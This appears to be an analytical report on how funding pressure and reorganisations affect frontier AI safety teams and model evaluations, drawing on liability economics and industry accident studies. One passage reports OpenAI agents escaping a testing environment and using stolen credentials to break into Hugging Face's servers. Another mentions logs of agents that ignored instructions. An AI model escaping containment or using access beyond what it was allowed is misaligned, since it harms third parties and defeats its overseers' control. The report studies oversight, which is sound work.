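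Dispersal does not have to end this way. Ahlawat and colleagues found that at the companies where AI ethics was best established, products had to pass an ethics review before release, as well as privacy and security reviews. Some teams had built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to test changes. Procedures like these can outlast the team that wrote them, although one interviewee pointed out that engineers could see a fairness score without acting on it. A frontier developer that moved its evaluators into product groups would lose less if its release process still required their tests and gave someone the power to stop a launch.

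### When a company cannot pay for the harm it could cause

Even if executives could measure prevented harm perfectly, some companies would still have a financial reason to spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on testing to remove a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The testing prevents $40 million of harm on average, so a company that would have to pay for all the harm should test, for an average net saving of $30 million.

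Now suppose the company has only $300 million to lose. If the accident happens, the company goes bankrupt, and the victims or the public bear the other $1.7 billion. Removing a 2% chance of losing $300 million is worth $6 million to the owners, so they save $4 million by skipping the test. With these numbers, any company with less than $500 million at stake would also skip the test if its owners cared only about money.

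*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models the general case of a party that is "judgment proof", meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court awards against it. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident would do harm *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral company that is liable for any harm it causes, but whose assets, *y*, are smaller than *L*, will instead minimise *x + p(x)y*. The poorer the company is, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

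The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents. Anthropic, for example, could cover a $2 billion accident many times over, so it would bear the full loss. For such a company, the argument matters only for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company is worth, such as a pandemic.

For harm on that scale, a fall in a company's valuation can make prevention a bad investment for its shareholders, even if the company has plenty of cash. Take a developer worth $1 trillion that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. A safety programme that removed the risk would save the world $5 billion on average and save the shareholders $1 billion. If it cost $500 million, the shareholders would want it. If the company's value then fell to $300 billion, the programme would save them only $300 million, and they would be better off without it, even though the danger to everyone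 else would be the same.

Legal rules can narrow this gap. The examples so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose $5 million of testing halves the chance of the $2 billion accident, from 2% to 1%, and a court would regard the testing as sufficient care. Under strict liability, testing reduces the expected liability of the company with $300 million to lose by only $3 million, so the company skips it. Under negligence, testing also frees the company from liability for the accidents that still happen. Its expected liability then falls by $6 million, so it runs the tests. Shavell proves that, for this reason, some companies too poor to take proper care under strict liability will take it under negligence.

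Liability insurance is of limited help. A fairly priced policy covering the whole $2 billion would cost $40 million, of which $34 million would pay for harm that the company could otherwise leave to its victims. Owners who are indifferent to risk would therefore not buy it. Risk-averse owners might, but if the insurer could not check how carefully they tested their models, coverage would give them less reason to test.

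A company might also avoid liability because nobody traces the harm to it. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates this problem from the inability to pay because it affects rich companies too. If investigators had a 50% chance of discovering that a particular model had helped an attacker, the $10 million test would be worth $20 million to a company able to pay in full, which is half of what it would be worth to society.

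A short planning horizon can be enough to stop a company from funding prevention, even if nothing limits its liability. If the 2% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of an accident in the next year is about 0.2%. A manager who has to balance this year's budget would then value the test at $4 million at a company that could pay the full $2 billion, and at $600,000 at the company with $300 million. A funding contraction shortens horizons because a company that may run out of money next year gains little from spending that pays off in five years.

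The threat of bankruptcy gives the people running a weak company a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but the calculation already counts bankruptcy as the loss of $300 million. It gives them a further reason to run the test only if they value the company's survival more than the owners' stake is worth. They might, since founders care about their reputations and many safety staff joined because of the mission. If they treated the company's collapse as a $600 million loss, the test would be worth $12 million to them and they would run it. But a company that already had an even chance of failing for other reasons would have only half as much to lose, so this motive is weakest at the companies in the worst trouble.

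### Evidence from factories, airlines and mines

There are too few frontier developers to test these ideas statistically, but economists have used long accident records from other industries to see whether safety gets worse when money is short.

The most detailed study covers workplace injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 companies. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. An increase in debt equal to about 22% of a company's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, relative to the average. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this is larger than existing estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

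Cohn and Wardlaw's results for cash were weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself in other years. Perhaps well-run companies have both more cash and fewer accidents. To better isolate the effect of cash, they studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

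| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries at affected workplaces | Estimated effect of a large cash-flow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits, which gained cash | About 2% fewer | 8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt falling due, which lost cash | About 3% more | 11.9% |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | About 2% fewer for each doubling of the price | 8.4% |

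Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise the percentages in the last column, but these are extrapolations to a change in yearly cash flow worth almost 15% of a company's assets. The injury changes they actually estimated were only a few per cent. Each test also has weaknesses. The workplaces hit by the credit crisis differed from their comparison group in several ways, and the oil test rests on 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But all three results point the same way, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits them all. A shortage of money probably causes more injuries, though the effect is modest.

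Wardlaw said in the Canadian Occupational Safety article *Debt linked to workplace injuries* that companies short of cash tend to pay their lenders at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is hard to measure or takes years to appear. Companies seem to do this even when it costs them money in the end. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each extra injury cost a company about $99,000 in higher wages, lost working time and other expenses, but cautioned against taking the exact figure too seriously.

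Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that working conditions become more dangerous after a company breaks the terms of a loan, because its creditors then push it to cut costs. AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centres could face similar demands.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that rule-breaking differs from injury. A company short of money might keep up whatever inspectors check and cut spending on everything else. If Cohn and Wardlaw are right, an AI developer in financial trouble might keep the tests a regulator asks to see while dropping others that matter more.

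Airlines are a closer comparison to the AI case, because their accidents are rare and can kill many people at once. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Each averaged 1.35 accidents a year, including nonfatal ones. Rose used a statistical model designed for counts of rare events and controlled for the number and length of flights, among other things. She compared accidents with the airline's profit margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was stronger among small and medium-sized ones. Earlier studies had found little connection, but they covered fewer airlines over shorter periods and could easily have missed one because accidents are so rare.

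Two later studies, as Cohn and Wardlaw summarise them, also suggest that financial trouble affects how airlines operate. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected accident risk, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. These companies have the least left to lose, so the result fits Shavell's argument well. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Passengers notice lost bags at once and can fly with someone else next time, so this suggests that customers' reactions are not always enough to protect quality.

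Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were most likely to have accidents when their financial results were close to their targets, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% of distance from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen doubted that managers were consciously trading safety for profit. But a manager who is slightly short of the target can reach it by making small savings, which wouldn't be enough for one who is far below it.

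Earnings targets seem to matter in other industries too. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injuries rose at companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. Such companies aren't necessarily short of cash, and their managers may be cutting back on safety because investors can't easily see it. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell significantly after private-equity firms bought companies, even though such buyouts usually add a lot of debt. They attribute the improvement to relief from short-term pressure. Anthropic has just moved in the other direction by going public, and analysts will now publish forecasts of its profits every quarter. Its co-founders hold a majority of the votes, which should make it easier for them to miss a forecast.

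Booms can also be dangerous. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because stopping work to make a mine safer meant losing output that was now worth more. Injuries fell when mines received more cash without a rise in the price of their metal, but the pressure to produce generally had the larger effect.

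Something similar probably happened in AI. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, told Duffy in 2023 that technology companies were in a "super, super tight race" and probably did not want teams slowing them down. A downturn that cooled the race might therefore relieve one cause of neglect while making another worse. But a downturn may not slow AI developers the way low prices slow a mine, because a developer losing customers may decide that it urgently needs a better model.

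### Rare harm to people outside the company

In these studies, the people harmed were mostly employees, airline passengers and crew, who can penalise a careless company by asking for higher wages or taking their business elsewhere. Rose points out that passengers, staff and insurers all have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety and penalise neglect. If an AI model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would never have dealt with the developer, so they could not have restrained it in these ways beforehand. Without that restraint, financial pressure could do more damage to AI safety work than it did to safety in factories.

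Federal rules also set minimum standards for airline maintenance and training throughout the period Rose studied, so airlines could save money on either only by going down to the minimum or breaking the rules. AI developers have more room to cut prevention work where the law requires less of them.

Mistaken cuts to prevention work are hard to notice when the harm is rare. A factory that cuts its safety training may see more injuries within a year or two. Suppose instead that an AI developer dismisses half its evaluators, doubling the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.4%. The chance of getting through the next three years without one falls only from 99.4% to 98.8%. The executives who made the cut would almost certainly see no catastrophe in that time and might conclude the company had never needed those evaluators. A rival looking for savings could draw the same conclusion.

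Some frontier safety teams can show measurable results. Safeguards staff can count the accounts they ban, and monitoring staff can show executives a log of agents that ignored instructions. Their position is roughly that of Twitter's moderators, who fared better in the cuts than its safety engineers and policy staff. Evaluators testing for abilities that no model has yet shown, and alignment researchers working on systems that do not exist yet, would find it hardest to defend their budgets with numbers.

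Safety teams' best protection may be a chief executive who believes the danger is real. The limited-liability argument depends on owners caring only about their own losses, but some founders of AI companies say they started them because they feared a catastrophe. Such a founder could overrule the ranking and pay for a test that loses the company money. That decision would be expensive in a year when the company was also laying off other staff, and investors could not easily tell whether it had been worth it.

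## What has happened to frontier safety teams since 2024

Frontier developers had little trouble raising money between 2024 and the summer of 2026, but they broke up or moved several safety teams. Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason in any of the best-known cases. Most of these cases were at OpenAI, so they may reflect that company more than the industry.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

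In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The last part of that promise made it less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI's total computing power later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would have this computing power throughout the four years or get a fixed amount to spread over them.

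The team got much less computing power than it expected, however OpenAI's 20% pledge is interpreted. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more and that it never received close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left on friendlier terms and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

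OpenAI was attracting investors easily at the time, and in October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. But even a well-funded company can be short of chips, because data centres take a long time to build. The Superalignment team lost out on the available chips to colleagues who were training new models and running ChatGPT. In a funding contraction, safety researchers would face the same competition with fewer new chips arriving.

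OpenAI also lost many individual safety researchers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune that August that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his estimate depends on whom he counted. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", which suggests disillusionment more than layoffs.

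Some of these people continued the same work elsewhere. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks to lead alignment research. Resignations during a boom can weaken one developer without shrinking the field. In a downturn, fewer people would probably resign, but those who lost their jobs would find fewer developers hiring.

Two smaller OpenAI teams also disappeared while the company was expanding. In October 2024, weeks after completing the $6.6 billion funding round, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving, partly to write more freely.

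In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to explain to staff and the public its mission of making AI benefit humanity. Platformer reported that the team's six or seven members were moving to other jobs in the company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation. Despite its name, the team did little technical alignment research and was not responsible for testing models, so its closure probably had little effect on how thoroughly OpenAI's models were evaluated.

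### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team mattered much more to testing. The company created it in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm and to design ways to contain the danger. OpenAI was still willing to spend heavily on this work at the end of 2025, when it advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus shares.

OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of streamlining before a share listing.

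In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) summarised the *Financial Times* report for The Next Web and later added OpenAI's reply. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

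Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that senior people in existing teams now each handle one kind of danger, overseen by one executive. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

OpenAI's reply answers part of the criticism. The 2025 version of its safety framework tracks the same three kinds of danger, so each still has a named leader, and those leaders have a common boss. But the reply doesn't settle whether anyone below Jain has the time and information to consider the risks together. Suppose the cyber and biology specialists each find that a model falls just below their danger threshold. Both groups could report that the model had passed, although an attacker might use both abilities in one plan. A team responsible for the whole assessment should be more likely to notice this combined risk.

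A reasonable argument for splitting the work up is that a cyber evaluator who sits with the people building cyber tools will learn about new abilities early and can get help with difficult tests. But colleagues who want the model released may now influence the evaluator's workload and promotion.

The report was more worrying because it came when OpenAI had more reason than usual to want a strong team assessing catastrophic risk. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

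Preparedness is the case with the clearest link to finance, because of OpenAI's planned listing, but the "streamlining" apparently saved no salaries. OpenAI may have wanted to show investors a simpler organisation or to make decisions about releases more quickly. Both would be commercial motives that a company could have without being short of cash.

### Google's move

Google kept its team together but moved it elsewhere in the company. In August 2026, news emerged that about 90 people in the AI Responsibility team would move from Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due to finish in early September.

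The team tests whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically, which is closer to the work of a responsible-AI team than a frontier safety team. Several members worried that the move would limit their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by Quartz. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

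Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that the team would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. King also said that Google would continue to support publication of the team's research. Google said it was bringing safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over its models and products.

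A reorganisation meant to speed up model development is a more plausible explanation for the change to Google's 90-person team than cost-cutting. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Even at $2 million a year per member, the team would cost $180 million, less than 0.1% of that sum. Google was under pressure from delays and the loss of talented staff, and was concentrating its AI leadership in California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, with an emphasis on quick results.

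Whether the move hurts safety depends on what happens when the evaluators and the developers disagree. Moving out of DeepMind could make the evaluators more independent of developers rushing to finish a model. But other staff in their new division have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, which gives the division a reason to avoid embarrassing results. The evaluators still depend on DeepMind for access to unfinished models. King's assurances will be easier to keep while Google has spare money and computing power.

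### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

OpenAI parted ways with three researchers and said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On October 9, after the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publicly specify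 what they had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

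Both accounts could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between the accounts without knowing what the three shared and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a product engineer for the same breach.

The dismissals were probably not meant to save money, because three salaries make no visible difference to a company losing billions of dollars a quarter. The autumn market fall can't explain them either, because the news came out more than a week before Nvidia's shares peaked on October 9. OpenAI had already begun to struggle with its funding round in September, but neither side has linked the dismissals to it.

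The damage could still extend beyond the three researchers. In their letter, they said they feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. If employees now check every message to an evaluator with a lawyer, outside investigations will be slower and will probably find less, even if OpenAI replaces all three researchers.

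### People, accountable teams and independence

Headlines about a company "gutting" its safety team can describe different losses. Sometimes skilled people leave, and sometimes they all stay but no single team is responsible for the result any more. A team can also stay whole but lose its independence, because its managers have a stake in what it finds or its members are afraid to report bad news.

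| Change | People | Single accountable team | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders and other researchers resigned | Lost | Work moved into general research groups |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Moved to other jobs | Lost | Little direct effect on model testing |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 | No reported job losses | Disputed | Specialists work inside other teams |
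| Google, AI Responsibility, August 2026 | Google promised the same headcount | Kept | Some staff expected it to weaken |
| OpenAI, three dismissals, by October 2026 | Three researchers dismissed | No reported change | Those dismissed say colleagues are now less open |

Of these changes, only staff losses save a developer much money. Moving 90 evaluators to another division does not lower the payroll, and neither does replacing one team with three specialist leaders. Most of these changes are therefore poor evidence that companies were trying to save money on safety, and better evidence that a safety team can lose influence while its employer is growing.

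Losing people also affects evaluation coverage most directly, because with fewer evaluators, some tests are run late or not at all. A company that has lost its accountable team may run every test and still fail to notice a gap between two specialists' work. If a team has lost its independence, managers could water down its conclusions or release the model anyway, even with 100% coverage on paper, and counts of staff and completed tests would not show this.

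Reorganisations can nevertheless make later cuts easier, as they did at Microsoft before it closed its ethics team. Journalists will probably hear about it if a developer eliminates a 30-person evaluation team. But if the developer has already divided those 30 people among six product groups, and each group loses two of them in a general round of layoffs, it will have dismissed 12 evaluators, or 40%, without closing any safety team.

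### Where safety work has grown

Some safety teams grew during the same boom. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers reported in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. By those figures, the team nearly doubled in about 20 months. This was a different team from the one that Google moved in 2026, and the figures are now more than two years old. Still, news about closures gives a lopsided picture, since a team that hires steadily rarely makes headlines.

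Anthropic is the clearest recent example of growth. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). They came from teams that train new models or run finished ones for customers. The transfers increased work on safety at the expense of some work on capabilities, and Anthropic could reverse them as easily as it made them.

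In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to copy it. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

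*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development. In September, the company had given outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). That should make the evaluators more independent, because they can see how the company works between releases and don't have to negotiate access each time.

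*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it.

Anthropic made these choices while AI shares were falling, so a bad market does not automatically lead a developer to neglect safety. But Anthropic had just completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Giving up six weeks is easier for a company with plenty of cash than for one that may run out within a year.

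The delay may have saved Anthropic money in the short term by reducing its need to rent expensive computing power at short notice, though nothing in Amodei's explanation suggests that this was the motive. A stronger test would be whether a developer kept paying for safety work after cutting its spending on everything else.

Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. His complaint, like those at OpenAI, was about priorities rather than a shrinking budget.

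### Since the market began to fall

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has cut safety staff to save money since October 2026. The most prominent changes at OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit that description. OpenAI attributed its three dismissals to a breach of its information rules, and Anthropic moved people towards safety work. Meta, xAI or Microsoft may still have made such cuts, and OpenAI or Google may have made less publicised ones.

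A small cut would be hard to detect from outside because developers don't routinely publish the size of their safety teams. A company short of money would probably begin by not replacing people who resign. If a 100-person safety team loses 15 people in a year and replaces five, it shrinks by 10% without layoffs. The only public signs might be fewer job advertisements and shorter test reports, and both would take months to appear.

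OpenAI is the most likely to make an early cut because of its losses and its trouble raising money. It has already spread its catastrophic-risk specialists among other teams, so outsiders would need staffing figures for each kind of risk to see whether the work was shrinking.

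## How a smaller budget would thin out model evaluations

A developer that lost a third of its evaluators could still report a result for every test in its safety framework, because the remaining evaluators could make most tests shorter, smaller or easier. How much the cut weakened the testing would depend on which steps need people, which need computing power, and how often the company releases a new model.

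### From threat model to release decision

An evaluation of biological risk starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model and which obstacles it would help them overcome. OpenAI is preparing four detailed scenarios for models more capable than its current ones. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity experts to work out which obstacles matter most and how to test for them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. The workshop alone took 50 days of experts' time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, approves each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation because the company consults outsiders but does not commit to having them check the finished threat model.

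Writing the tests also requires scarce experts. For one test of practical laboratory skill, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. Another 12 experts answered the questions so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. The company set its warning level at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because recent models score so well. For three harder tests, it obtained unpublished laboratory results from scientific collaborators and surveyed 14 outside experts about what score should cause concern.

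Some evaluations need people to work with the model. For Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams of three work on catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of AI models. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Six biologists spent 16 hours working with AI experts on a beneficial problem, to see whether such teams could match world-leading specialists. These exercises involved at least 31 people, 21 of them with doctorates, and Anthropic needed other experts to grade the results. The evaluators also needed a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

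Cyber evaluations depend more on computing power. OpenAI had Astra try to break into a web browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no hints from the staff supervising it. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. OpenAI published these running times but not the computing bill or the hours its experts spent.

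The last step in an evaluation is to decide what the results mean. Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its model Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It released Astra on September 3. A smaller team might still have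 noticed the danger in August, but it would have had more trouble checking the safeguards by September.

### What the tests cost

No frontier developer appears to publish the staff hours, budget, or full-time headcount behind its evaluations. Google's AI Responsibility team has 90 people, but it does other work besides evaluation.

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of the computing costs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that it costs about $9,500 to test one AI agent on PaperBench, in which the agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. One academic project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result might take eight runs of each test, which would raise the project's bill to about $320,000.

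That cost would strain a university's budget, but it is less than the $555,000 salary OpenAI offered its head of preparedness. A frontier developer would therefore save little by skipping such tests, though its largest internal tests may cost far more. It could save more by employing fewer evaluators and hiring fewer outside experts.

New tests can also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder cyber test built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Buying information about 20 such flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million.

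### How cuts and releases change coverage

Evaluation coverage can be estimated from staff time:

evaluation coverage = available hours ÷ required hours, capped at 1

The cap is there because a team cannot complete more than 100% of the testing its safety framework calls for.

Suppose a developer has 40 evaluators who can each spend 1,500 hours a year on testing, for a total of 60,000 hours. It releases six models a year and checks each for five kinds of risk. Each check takes 2,000 hours, so the developer needs all 60,000. If it dismisses 30% of the evaluators, the remaining 28 can supply only 42,000 hours.

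| Invented case | Available hours | Required hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 evaluators, six releases | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.00 |
| 28 evaluators, six releases | 42,000 | 60,000 | 0.70 |
| 28 evaluators, five releases | 42,000 | 50,000 | 0.84 |
| 28 evaluators, four releases | 42,000 | 40,000 | 1.00 |

If the downturn also forces the company to cut its releases to four, the smaller team can do everything the framework requires, with 2,000 hours to spare. But if competitors keep releasing models and the company feels it has to match them, the team will be 18,000 hours short. The company could skip nine of the year's 30 checks, or do all 30 but spend 1,400 hours on each instead of 2,000, which would be much harder to detect from outside.

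Fewer releases would probably help less than the table suggests, because some of the work doesn't depend on how many models a company releases. Evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy, for example. OpenAI retired several of its cyber and biology tests around the time of Astra's release. If 20,000 of the original 60,000 hours went on such work, four releases would require about 46,700 hours, and coverage would be 0.90.

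The same calculation applies to computing power, and the scarcer resource sets the limit. A team with all the staff it needs but only half the computing time has a coverage of 0.5, unless it can redesign the tests to need less computing time.

Releases would not necessarily slow down. A company short of money would probably postpone its largest training runs first, but it could keep improving and releasing smaller models. Anthropic released five models between May 28 and September 1, 2026. Three of them did not advance the frontier of what its models could do, according to Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Such releases need less testing than a new frontier model, but they still need some.

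### Shorter tests and fewer outside testers

Companies were already shortening tests when money was plentiful. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with later models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Both articles attribute the change to competition.

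The dates published by companies and evaluators broadly support that account. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them, though an AI model did much of the research and the author only spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
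| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table is a poor basis for a precise trend because the evaluators did different work and many models have no published dates. Still, the short periods began before the *Financial Times* report, and GPT-5's three weeks look like an exception. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

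The pressure had not eased by July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection with other testers, and its usage limits ruled out large experiments. The UK institute (AISI) could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all the serious cyber attacks they had verified.

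A developer can also invite fewer outsiders to test its models. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations kept their access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release. AISI still tested another developer's model, GPT-6 Astra, around the same time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

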